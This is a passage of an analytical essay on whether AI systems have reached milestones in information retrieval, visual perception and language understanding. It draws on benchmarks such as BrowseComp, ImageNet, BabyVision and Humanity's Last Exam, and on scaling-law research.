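The best-known test of an agent's ability to find information is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. OpenAI reported that people who had two hours for each question gave up on about 70 per cent of them. GPT-6 Astra now scores 91.5 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.4 per cent, according to OpenAI figures republished by Vellum, an AI software company. Some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. Chen and colleagues checked 1,005 of the questions and dropped 175, mostly because their annotators couldn't collect enough evidence for the stated answer.

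A score on the live web doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the search engine. Chen and colleagues separated the two by running different models with different search programs on a fixed collection of documents, using the 830 questions that passed their checks. They also gave two of the models all the relevant documents at the start, so those models didn't need to search. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of three models answered correctly.

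| Model | Keyword search | Best embedding search | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested |

The two weaker models struggled almost entirely with finding the evidence. GPT-4.1 failed on most questions when it had to search, but on only 6.5 per cent when it was given the evidence. Human annotators reviewed the remaining failures and confirmed that the documents contained enough to answer the questions, so the errors came from faulty reasoning.

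The number of possible combinations helps to explain the difference. Each question has about six relevant documents. Six documents form only 15 pairs and 20 triples, which a model can easily consider together, whereas the full collection contains more than 10<sup>27</sup> possible sets of six. Once a search has found the relevant documents, deriving the answer is a small problem. The test therefore provides little evidence about long derivations from many facts. Mathematics provides better evidence, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits that model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in the field.

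BrowseComp also doesn't test whether an agent can find every relevant item. Each question has a single short answer, so an agent can stop as soon as it has one that fits. A researcher who needs every clinical trial of a drug can't tell from the results whether one is missing. *AgentFugue* (2026) also uses WideSearch, a test in which agents fill in tables or lists from many separate sources and lose marks for omissions.

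The size of the collection also matters, and 100,195 documents are very few compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection to 9.8 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the best search program fell from 10 to 7 per cent. *CORE* (2026) uses a much larger version of the test, in which agents search 553 million documents.

### What scaling gave and what search gave

Scaled pretraining produced most of language models' ability to recall facts, without researchers having to write the facts down as they did for expert systems. Larger models from the same developer generally recall more. In Cheng and colleagues' memory test of 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, GPT-5 got 56 per cent right and the smaller GPT-5 mini got 16 per cent.

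Search makes up for much of this difference. Cheng and colleagues have a separate set of 1,884 questions for models with a search engine, on which GPT-5 scored 78 per cent and GPT-5 mini 68. The gap between them was 10 points, compared with 40 from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 46 points from memory (31 per cent against 76) but by only 11 with search (73 against 84). The two tests use different questions, so the scores don't show how much search improved any one model, but they do suggest that a system with a good search tool needs to remember much less. SimpleQA Verified gives more direct evidence, because models that got about half its questions right from memory were "near perfect" on the same questions with tools.

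The ability to find known facts came from several sources. Pretraining alone supplied recall, but search engines and their indexes were invented separately, some of them decades before language models. Models' skill at using them came largely from more reinforcement learning and run-time computation. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that doubts AGI's importance as a threshold, describes reinforcement learning for web search and other tools as the key innovation in o3.

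Deriving an answer from a few supplied documents seems to need less. GPT-4.1 got 93.5 per cent right even though it isn't a reasoning model, meaning that its developers didn't train it to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Machines have passed this milestone in the same loose sense that they have passed the vision milestone. They can find relevant facts in ordinary prose and draw conclusions from them, which no theorem prover or expert system could do, but they still make errors that those programs would not.

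### Whether a tool counts

That judgement assumes that a system gets credit for what it does with a search engine. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that it shouldn't. The paper defines AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult and tests those abilities separately, so that strength in one can't hide weakness in another. It calls retrieval-augmented generation a "capability contortion" that hides two weaknesses. Models can't reliably recall the knowledge in their weights, and retrieval is a poor substitute for the lasting memory of their own experience that they lack.

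One sample question from Hendrycks and colleagues asks what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned there, and a good answer would point this out. A search engine might reveal the mistake, but only if the system checks whether the campaign took place before describing the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of four points for avoiding confabulation.

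On the opposite view, a lawyer who looks up a statute is still competent, because much of her skill lies in knowing what to look for, recognising it when she finds it, and applying it to the case. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as Russell holds, it makes little difference whether she remembered the statute or looked it up.

Chen and colleagues' results largely support this view. With the same keyword search, accuracy ranged from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 55.9 per cent for GPT-5, a difference that must come from the models. But a better search program added 14 points to GPT-5's score and more than doubled GPT-4.1's. Finding things therefore depends on both the model and the tool, and a score for the combination can't be credited to either alone.

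Whether a model's search engine should count as part of its abilities depends on the purpose. Martin's claim is about effects on society, and customers get the model and its search engine together, so for that claim it should count. It should not count as evidence that scaling a network will produce every ability AGI needs, because engineers built the search engine separately. Confabulation is a failure in either case. A well-educated adult has forgotten or never learned most of the facts in these tests, but she can often tell when she doesn't know something and look it up. A system that can't tell when it doesn't know will leave some of its false answers unchecked, however good its search engine is.

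## Perception and object recognition

Perception, which Martin added to Russell's list, means working out facts about the surroundings from raw sensory input. Object recognition is the part of perception that involves identifying what kind of thing is in view. Programs overtook a trained human on the best-known recognition test in 2015. But the best models of late 2026 still miscount objects and misjudge directions in pictures that ordinary adults find easy.

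### Why pixels are a poor guide to objects

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for its red, green and blue brightness, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds three million numbers. Most of them may change if somebody moves the camera around a mug or closes the curtains, and a hand in front of the mug replaces some of its pixels. Two different mugs on the same table can produce more similar grids than one mug on two tables, so a program can't recognise mugs by comparing pixels with a stored example. Rules written by hand don't help much either. To apply a rule that mugs have handles, the program must first find the handle, which also looks different from every angle and may be out of sight.

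### Learned filters

A convolutional network detects small patterns first and combines them into larger ones. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of numbers that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results.

A three-by-three filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects vertical edges. On an evenly lit wall, the positive and negative terms cancel and the result is 0. Where a dark area with a pixel value of 10 meets a bright one on its right with a value of 200, the result is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. If brighter light raises every pixel by 50, the result is still 570. Because the same filter passes over the whole image, it finds the edge wherever it lies.

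A second layer of filters runs over the results of the first and responds to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to larger patterns, such as wheels or eyes, and the last one scores each category. The filters are learned rather than designed by hand. They start as random numbers, and training on labelled photographs adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors.

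This design copes with changes in position and some changes in lighting, but the network has to learn to handle other variation from examples. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *Deep Learning with Python* that networks can handle new camera angles or lighting only if their training data covers such variation extensively. His example is a network that classifies a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

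### The ImageNet competition

Networks of this kind need large numbers of labelled photographs. ImageNet provided over 14 million images, which online workers had sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same images and took the same test. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if the correct category wasn't among them.

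*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners' error rates. In 2010, before deep learning, the best program had an error rate of 28.2 per cent. The convolutional network AlexNet won in 2012 with 16.4 per cent, and the winning rate fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017. The organisers then retired this part of the competition.

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet is 5.1 per cent. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports the first published result below it, 4.94 per cent, but warns that this doesn't show that machines are better than people at recognising objects in general. Many of the human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed.

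The human figure also depends heavily on which human takes the test. It comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), where one annotator, after a good deal of practice with the categories, labelled 1,500 images. A second annotator labelled 258 and made errors on 12 per cent of them, twice the rate of the 2014 winner on the same pictures. An optimistic estimate of human ability, from 204 images, was 2.4 per cent. So programs passed the human level by 2014, in 2015 or in 2017, depending on which of these three figures one chooses. (The samples are small and differ from the full test set, so the last date is especially rough.)

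### Patches and tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it converts into lists of numbers. Multimodal models, which take in pictures and text, treat images in a similar way. In a typical design, the program cuts the image into square patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch contains 768 numbers, and a learned calculation turns them into a token, with a label for the patch's position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens.

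The network then repeatedly updates each token with information from the others. One step can connect a wheel at one edge of the picture with a wheel at the other, whereas a small convolutional filter combines only neighbouring pixels, so connecting distant ones takes many layers. Finally, the image tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence, and training adjusts the model to predict the text that goes with the picture. The resulting model can answer in any words instead of choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 categories. Some developers use token prediction to train even the part that processes images. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of a technical report, reports that the large Chinese model of that name learned to see in this way from scratch.

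Patches also cause difficulties. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could count 6 to 20 objects in a row ten tokens wide. It was right at least 93 per cent of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, 27 per cent when there were ten of each, and never when there were more objects than tokens. A simple statistical program recovered the right number every time from the same image tokens, so the tokens contained the information but the language model couldn't use it.

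### Naming, counting and tracing

A model can be excellent at naming objects but poor at counting them, locating them, tracing lines and judging which way somebody is facing. Naming the animal in a photograph requires enough evidence of a cat somewhere in it. Counting cats is harder because the model has to register each one exactly once. Locating something requires keeping track of where the evidence came from, and tracing a line through a tangle requires staying on the same line at every crossing. The last task may also require the model to adopt another person's point of view.

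In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities with 388 questions modelled on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. They rejected images that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 per cent, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4. When asked to count the blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack, the adults made no mistakes, while the best model scored 20.5 per cent. On a 20-question version for children, Gemini trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points. Chen and colleagues think models fail at such tasks because they turn shapes into verbal descriptions, which lose the exact contour of a puzzle piece or the identity of a winding line.

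Six months later, models were close to the adults' score. In Moonshot AI's own tests, published on the website introducing its model Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9 and Kimi K3 85.7 (Kimi, 2026). These models could write and run Python code, for instance to enlarge part of an image or measure it, whereas the January models had no such tools.

Tools may account for much of the improvement. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K3 scored 55 per cent on BabyVision when it answered directly. Resizing each image to suit the amount of fine detail in it raised the score to 74 per cent, and letting the model also zoom in on parts of the image while keeping the whole in view raised it to 81 per cent. These changes spread the same detail over more tokens without adding information to the image, roughly as a person does by leaning closer. On ZeroBench, a harder visual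 test, access to Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23 to 46 per cent, according to Moonshot, which counted a question as solved if one of five attempts succeeded.

Counting remains a weakness. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains 2,876 questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65.6 per cent, though this counts a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. The table shows the percentages for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on several abilities.

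| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| Tracing lines | 28.0 | 84.0 |
| Dealing with mirror images | 50.0 | 79.7 |
| Locating and understanding areas of text | 30.0 | 63.9 |
| Judging relative orientation | 23.1 | 56.5 |
| Counting | 10.7 | 27.5 |

In one picture, 106 rings were the same colour as a marked one. GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121, and other models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. In another, the misspelled word "cirto" stood in a jagged speech bubble. All four models that the researchers examined closely read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in every attempt. This resembles the mistake about the leopard-print sofa, since in both cases the answer matched what usually appears in such a picture instead of what was there.

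These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models go wrong in ordinary use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. Models count better in other pictures. On CountQA, one of the tests in Zhan and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 77 per cent without tools. Resizing and zooming, which had helped so much on BabyVision, lowered that score to 74 and raised Kimi K3's only from 70 to 72. Counting a crowd requires a reliable procedure for going through the objects one by one, which resizing and zooming don't provide.

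### Seeing in order to act

A robot clearing a table uses vision to decide where to put its hand. ERQA tests part of this ability in multimodal models, using questions about the kinds of images a robot has to interpret. Kimi K3 answered 69 per cent of them correctly without tools, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 75 per cent with resizing and zooming. The test doesn't involve movement, so a model that can identify the nearer cup may still be unable to guide a gripper to it.

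Speed is one obstacle. At maximum reasoning effort, Kimi K3 averaged about four minutes per question across five visual tests, and Qwen averaged 51 seconds. Both are too slow for a robot that has to catch a cup rolling off a table. A robot could use less reasoning, but when Zhan and colleagues lowered Kimi K3's effort to the minimum, its score on BabyVision fell from 81 to 58 per cent, even with their tools.

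Action also requires more reliability. A system can recover from a wrong answer on a test that allows three attempts, but a robot can't undo some errors, such as knocking over a glass. Small error rates also add up. If clearing the table takes 50 visual judgements and the robot gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right is only about 36 per cent, assuming the errors are independent and go uncorrected. In practice, the robot can catch some errors by seeing the result of each movement and correcting its aim.

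Acting makes perception easier in other ways too. A robot can move its camera to see behind a box or push two objects apart to find out whether they are joined, and engineers can give it sensors for depth and touch. A model given a single photograph can only infer these things. Scores on still images could therefore underestimate a robot's perception in some tasks and overestimate it in others, and only trials with physical robots can show which. GPT-5 scored four of ten points for visual processing under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. That definition leaves out touch and motor skills because it concerns the mind rather than the body, although guiding a hand by sight involves both.

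### Scale or new designs

Progress in object recognition required both new methods and scaling. Researchers had invented convolutional networks decades before 2012, and AlexNet succeeded largely because it combined them with far more labelled images and computation. This counts as scaling only loosely, because the method had to be invented first. From 2012 to 2017, however, teams in the ImageNet competition had the same training images, so the fall in the winning error rate from 16.4 to 2.25 per cent can't be due to more data. The 2015 winner, ResNet, was a new design whose main benefit was to allow more scaling. It added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, which made it possible to train much deeper networks.

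Multimodal training then extended recognition far beyond the competition's categories. Chollet holds that adding layers and data can't overcome the basic limits of networks that fit patterns to their training data. He is probably right that a network won't handle a kind of variation missing from that data, but captioned pictures of almost everything include most kinds. For naming objects, broad enough training data has been a good substitute for the flexibility he thinks networks lack.

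The evidence that size alone improves the rest of perception is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared four versions of the model Qwen3-VL with 4, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Their BabyVision scores were 14.6, 13.1, 17.4 and 22.2 per cent, so the largest model scored less than eight points higher than the smallest, despite being nearly sixty times its size. The scaling trends that OpenAI reported in 2020 covered images and video as well as text, but they concerned how well a network predicts data, which is a poor guide to whether it can count blocks. More run-time computation and better tools have clearly helped. GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol at tracing lines suggests that training has helped too, though we can't tell from the scores alone which change was responsible.

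### Whether perception has a finishing line

The ImageNet competition had a clear endpoint because its organisers fixed the pictures, categories and scoring in advance. But the date when models reached human level still varied by about three years, depending on which human they were compared with. Newer tests define human level in different ways. BabyVision compares models with adults who all had university degrees, while *KidVis* (2026) compares 20 models with three children aged six and seven, who averaged 95 per cent. HumanSightBench has no average human score because it includes only questions that all three of its human testers answered correctly.

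A test of that last kind can't show that a milestone has been passed. If a model makes one mistake in a thousand everyday pictures, someone could search a million pictures, collect a thousand mistakes, and make a test on which the model would score close to zero. People would also do badly on a test made from their own mistakes, and optical illusions are a collection of this kind. New failures will therefore always turn up, and their existence alone doesn't prove that machines see worse than people. The comparison depends on how common the failures are in the tasks people care about and whether a person would have made them too.

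How close models come to human perception also depends on whether tool use counts. On BabyVision, the best models score within about four points of adults when they can use Python to enlarge images, but without such help Kimi K3 trails adults by 39 points. For practical purposes the help should count, since people also lean closer and count with a finger. But it is unavailable when there is no time to write a program, such as when a robot has to catch a falling cup.

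A fair verdict has to specify the task, the human comparison, the tools and the required reliability. Machines have passed the milestone for naming common objects in photographs by almost any reasonable set of these criteria. They haven't passed it for counting crowded objects, and they still judge orientation unreliably. They have improved so quickly at tracing lines that a verdict from early 2026 would already be wrong. Martin's assumption that perception had dropped off the list by 2019 therefore holds for recognition, which was the most obvious failure in 1990. The other weaknesses became obvious only once programs could recognize objects.

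## Understanding language, and what scaling text prediction can deliver

Martin expected scaling to produce human-like language comprehension before most of Russell's other milestones, because models are pretrained to predict text. Whether he was right depends on how much a network must learn about language and the world to predict text well, and on how much later training added.

### What a network learns by predicting

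During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers measure its error as loss. If the model gave the right token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 1/2, 3 bits when *p* is 1/8 and 0 when *p* is 1. The model's overall loss is its average loss per token over a large amount of text.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gwern describes what a network learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. The network gets down to about 5 by learning that "e" is more common than "z" and how often spaces occur. Learning spelling, punctuation and plurals brings the loss to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences start to make sense, and knowing facts helps it predict text.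 For example, a network that has learned the order of the American presidents can better predict the name that follows "Jefferson was President after".

Later improvements are tiny on this scale. A model that chooses at random between "he" and "she" for a woman called Janelle makes mistakes that any reader would notice, but correcting them all lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone died ten sentences ago lowers it by ten-thousandths of a bit or less. gwern argues that once a network has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only on passages where prediction requires knowledge of causes, other people's motives or logic.

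A network can memorise answers instead of reasoning, but this takes far more storage as the numbers get longer. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A network can store some of the sums it has seen, but it can't store them all, and a general procedure for addition takes up much less room than a full table. Gwern argues that, with enough examples, the simplest set of parameters that predicts arithmetic well is one that does arithmetic.

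He never found this argument fully convincing. It shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand a great deal, but not that training will produce a nearly perfect one. The useful passages might be too rare, or the network might keep learning trivia and never learn to reason.

Some abilities may not be necessary for good prediction. In pretraining, the network always receives the writer's words up to the point where it has to predict, so it can continue a proof or a plot well without being able to plan one, because the writer has already chosen the direction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) therefore warns that a model can beat people at prediction and still be poor at planning. It also cites work in which networks could learn certain multi-step problems only when the training text spelled out each step. Writers often leave such steps out. Good prediction doesn't strictly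 require truth either, since the best way to predict a text by someone who believes a myth is to repeat the myth.

### The scaling law

In the paper that prompted the 2020 exchange, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the loss of many networks to one formula:

*L*(*x*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + (*x*<sub>0</sub>/*x*)<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *x* is the quantity developers increase, which may be the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation used for training, as long as the other two aren't limiting performance. *L*(*x*) is the resulting loss. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large *x* became, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The second term is the reducible loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities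 are from the true ones. The constant *x*<sub>0</sub> is the value of *x* at which the reducible loss would equal 1, and the exponent *a* determines how fast the reducible loss falls as *x* grows.

Suppose that *a* is 0.05 and *x* is computation. Ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. To halve the reducible loss, developers need 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times the computation. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If the irreducible part is 2 and the reducible part is 1, ten times the computation reduces the total from 3 to 2.89, or about 4 per cent.

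The exponent makes an enormous difference, as the table shows for three of the exponents that Henighan and colleagues give for computation.

| Data | Exponent | Cut from ten times the computation | Computation needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 by 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% | 38 times |
| Images of 32 by 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| Language | 0.048 | 10% | about 1.9 million times |

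The language figures refer to the whole loss, because Henighan and colleagues couldn't estimate the irreducible part even with data from GPT-3. This probably makes language look harder than it is, because if part of the loss is irreducible, the rest must be falling proportionally faster than the total.

Nobody has a settled explanation for why the curve has this shape. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes one based on the text itself. It assumes that uncertainty about the next token shrinks by a power law, towards some floor, as the preceding text gets longer. It then treats the fall in loss as a sum of small gains, one for each extra token of context the model has learned to use. On this theory, better models are better partly because they can connect words that are further apart. This fits gwern's account, in which the patterns networks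 learn last, such as who has died, depend on distant sentences.

### Loss and abilities

Nobody can tell from this curve what a model can do. Henighan and colleagues asked GPT-3 and smaller models of the same family who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave no sensible answer. Larger ones put most of their probability on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models got larger, but a user would have noticed three distinct stages.

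A small fall in average prediction loss can also come with a large gain in an ability that matters. When Henighan and colleagues trained image predictors further to classify photographs, larger models kept improving at classification, even at sizes where prediction loss had almost levelled off. But lower loss doesn't bring every kind of improvement. On mathematics problems harder than those in the training data, a larger model did no better than a smaller one with the same training loss.

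Averages over many tests are easier to forecast than single abilities. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that overall scores follow an S-shaped curve as computation grows and are moderately predictable. Scores on individual tasks are harder to predict, though forecasts still do better than chance. A forecaster might therefore roughly predict the next model's overall score without knowing whether it will be able to multiply.

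### Where human level lies on the curve

Kokotajlo had asked where people fall on the curve, and a popular answer was that they were still well ahead of GPT-3. A widely cited presentation gave humans a perplexity of 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. (Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words among which a predictor is choosing.) But researchers had derived the human figure from ratings of how human sentences seemed, extrapolating far beyond the weak models they had tested, without measuring people's predictions.

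*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at predicting the next token. Sixty participants worked through passages from web pages, guessing each token before they saw it. They were right on 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than average.

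The comparison is a little unfair to people, who aren't used to tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. Models also have to give probabilities, not just a best guess. So in a second experiment, 54 people judged how likely one candidate token was compared with another, and Shlegeris and colleagues calculated a human perplexity from their answers. It was again worse than that of small models, though this estimate is rougher because it rests on 120 passages and assumes that people choose their probabilities rationally.

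By this measure, text prediction reached human level with GPT-2 in 2019, a year before Martin and Kokotajlo discussed when it would. Yet even GPT-3 was worse than people at answering questions and writing code. Martin's inference from human-level prediction to human-like comprehension therefore fails, because a model can match people's overall prediction score by doing better on easy words and worse on the few that require thought. To match people's comprehension, a model has to predict text far better than they do.

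Another approach compares the model with people at writing, a task that suits people better. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) discusses a proposal that a model has certainly reached human level at a task once nobody can tell its work from an expert's. If a reader needs several papers to distinguish a model from a talented scientist, the model can do science.

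The reducible loss is the average number of bits of evidence against the model that each human-written token provides, so it determines how much text an ideal judge would need. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs 6.6 bits. If the reducible loss is 0.1 bits per token, that takes about 66 tokens, or a short paragraph. If it is 0.001 bits, it takes about 6,600 tokens, the length of a long essay. But with an exponent of 0.05, reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.001 bits per token would take 10<sup>40</sup> times the computation.

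That seems to rule out success by pretraining alone, but real judges are much slower than ideal ones, and the true exponent for the reducible part may be higher. Sempere points out that the proposal also sets only an upper limit. A model could program better than any human and still have a style that immediately identifies it as a machine. He adds that the law behind the forecast has four adjustable numbers as well as the constant, and that most of the uncertainty is about whether the law will continue to hold.

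### Extrapolating GPT-3's scores

Because the loss is a poor measure of usefulness, the researcher Lukas Finnveden also extrapolated test scores in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). He took the published results of eight models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3, on tests that included translation, trivia, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He plotted the scores against each model's loss, extended the trends, and used scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to reach a given loss.

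Finnveden concluded that nearly perfect scores would require at least about a thousand times more computation, which would have cost around $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more computation would be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, but he expected better software and cheaper hardware to cut this to $1 billion to $10 billion within ten years. He thought such a model could easily automate many tasks in customer service and routine office work, but probably not most of the economy.

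GPT-3's scores fitted the trend set by the smaller models, except on arithmetic and unscrambling words, where they stayed flat and then rose sharply. Finnveden suspected that these were narrow tasks with a trick to them, so he took the other results as a sign that sudden jumps across a wide range of tasks were unlikely.

Finnveden (2023) later published two updates. GPT-4, which by one estimate took about 60 times as much computation as GPT-3, had reported scores on only four of the tests. On average, those scores were right on the trend. GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions, and worse on pronouns and on reading passages that require arithmetic. Researchers had meanwhile found that training smaller models on more text could give a lower loss for the same computation, which brought the forecast forward.

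Nobody can now score the forecast conclusively, because it concerned models that developers scaled up "naively" and tested with a few examples in the prompt, and developers have since added a great deal of further training. The forecast was right, though, about the direction of change and in expecting steady progress. Many of the tests of that period are now too easy for leading models, which exceed 90 per cent on the popular multiple-choice test MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

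### From pronouns to expert exams

Researchers once hoped that a small, well-chosen test could show whether a program understood language. In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the example of city councillors who refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Because only the verb differs, a reader can't work out the meaning from grammar alone and has to know something about councillors and demonstrators.

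In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs. Each question uses one sentence of a pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as picking the nearest noun is right only half the time. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs eventually beat the test. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first to do so scored 57.1 per cent, in 2018. The best score reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November.

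Tests then became much harder. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. One question is who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the organisers automatically rejected every question that existing models could answer. This left about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted questions, which experts then narrowed down.

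When Humanity's Last Exam launched, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3 per cent. In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that does research for up to half an hour, scored 26.6 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reported. Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record a year later with 48.4 per cent. On the latest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 61.4 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 has 59.1. Human experts score around 90 per cent in their own fields, but no person is an expert in all of them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* already lists the exam among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

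The rise exaggerates progress somewhat, because the organisers had removed every question that the models of the time could answer. The exam also tests specialised knowledge and reasoning more than comprehension. A person could understand every word of the question about Jason without knowing the answer. Few people now doubt that the best models can follow a question, so test designers look for failures in other abilities.

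### High scores without understanding

A model might pass a test of understanding without understanding anything. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of Levesque's test questions, that clever engineers would find tricks for Winograd's sentences while ignoring the larger problem. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had helped create the test, concede that he was right. They think solving these sentences doesn't show that a program has common sense, let alone intelligence.

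*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-3 period, offers an explanation for this. A network trained on points from the curve *y* = *x*<sup>2</sup> can fit them closely but go wrong outside their range, because it interpolates between the examples without finding the rule. The essay suggests that language models work in much the same way. GPT-3 wrote that a horse has four eyes. On multiple-choice questions about physics concepts, it scored 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, although its training text probably included the relevant principles.

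Networks do sometimes find the rule. The essay itself reports that small networks trained on certain arithmetical operations suddenly went from poor results to perfect ones. But it also gives a counterexample from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules. Researchers trained a network on more than a million boards, and it still couldn't learn to predict two steps ahead, even though it was large enough to represent the rules exactly. So gwern's claim that enough data will push a network from memorising to understanding is true only in some cases.

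The examples from GPT-3 are now mainly of historical interest. One model's success on many different tests is harder to attribute to a trick than a specialised program's success on one, because a trick that works for pronouns won't also work for law, chemistry and poetry. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were new when the organisers collected them, but they are now public and could end up in training data. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a separate set that the organisers keep private to detect this.

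New results are even better evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. No model could have copied that progress from its training text. A sceptic can still say that the model recombined known techniques, as mathematicians also do.

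Kelly and colleagues also provide the best recent evidence for the other side. They collected 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar questions. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. Somebody who understands an easy question doesn't usually fail a slight variation of it.

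However, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89 per cent of the time, so occasional slips would account for most of the drop. Of all the wrong answers, 73 per cent were failures of visual perception, a weakness that other tests had already found. The results are therefore better evidence about reliability and visual perception than about comprehension of text.

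Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "understanding". If it means answering new questions correctly, including variations designed to catch models that rely on tricks, the best models understand most ordinary text, though less dependably than a careful reader. No test score can settle whether they understand if the word means having the right kind of internal process. Russell's view of intelligence fits the first meaning better, because he wants machines to read in order to learn and act. A leading model would now answer his roller-skating question easily.

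### How much came from pretraining

Language models got most of their ordinary comprehension from pretraining. Programs scored near chance on Winograd's sentences until researchers began to use large pretrained networks, and then scores rose to 90 per cent in under two years. Pretraining alone wasn't quite enough, since the programs that scored above 90 per cent had also trained on similar problems. GPT-3 shows the effect of pretraining more clearly because it had no further training. It could still translate, answer trivia questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

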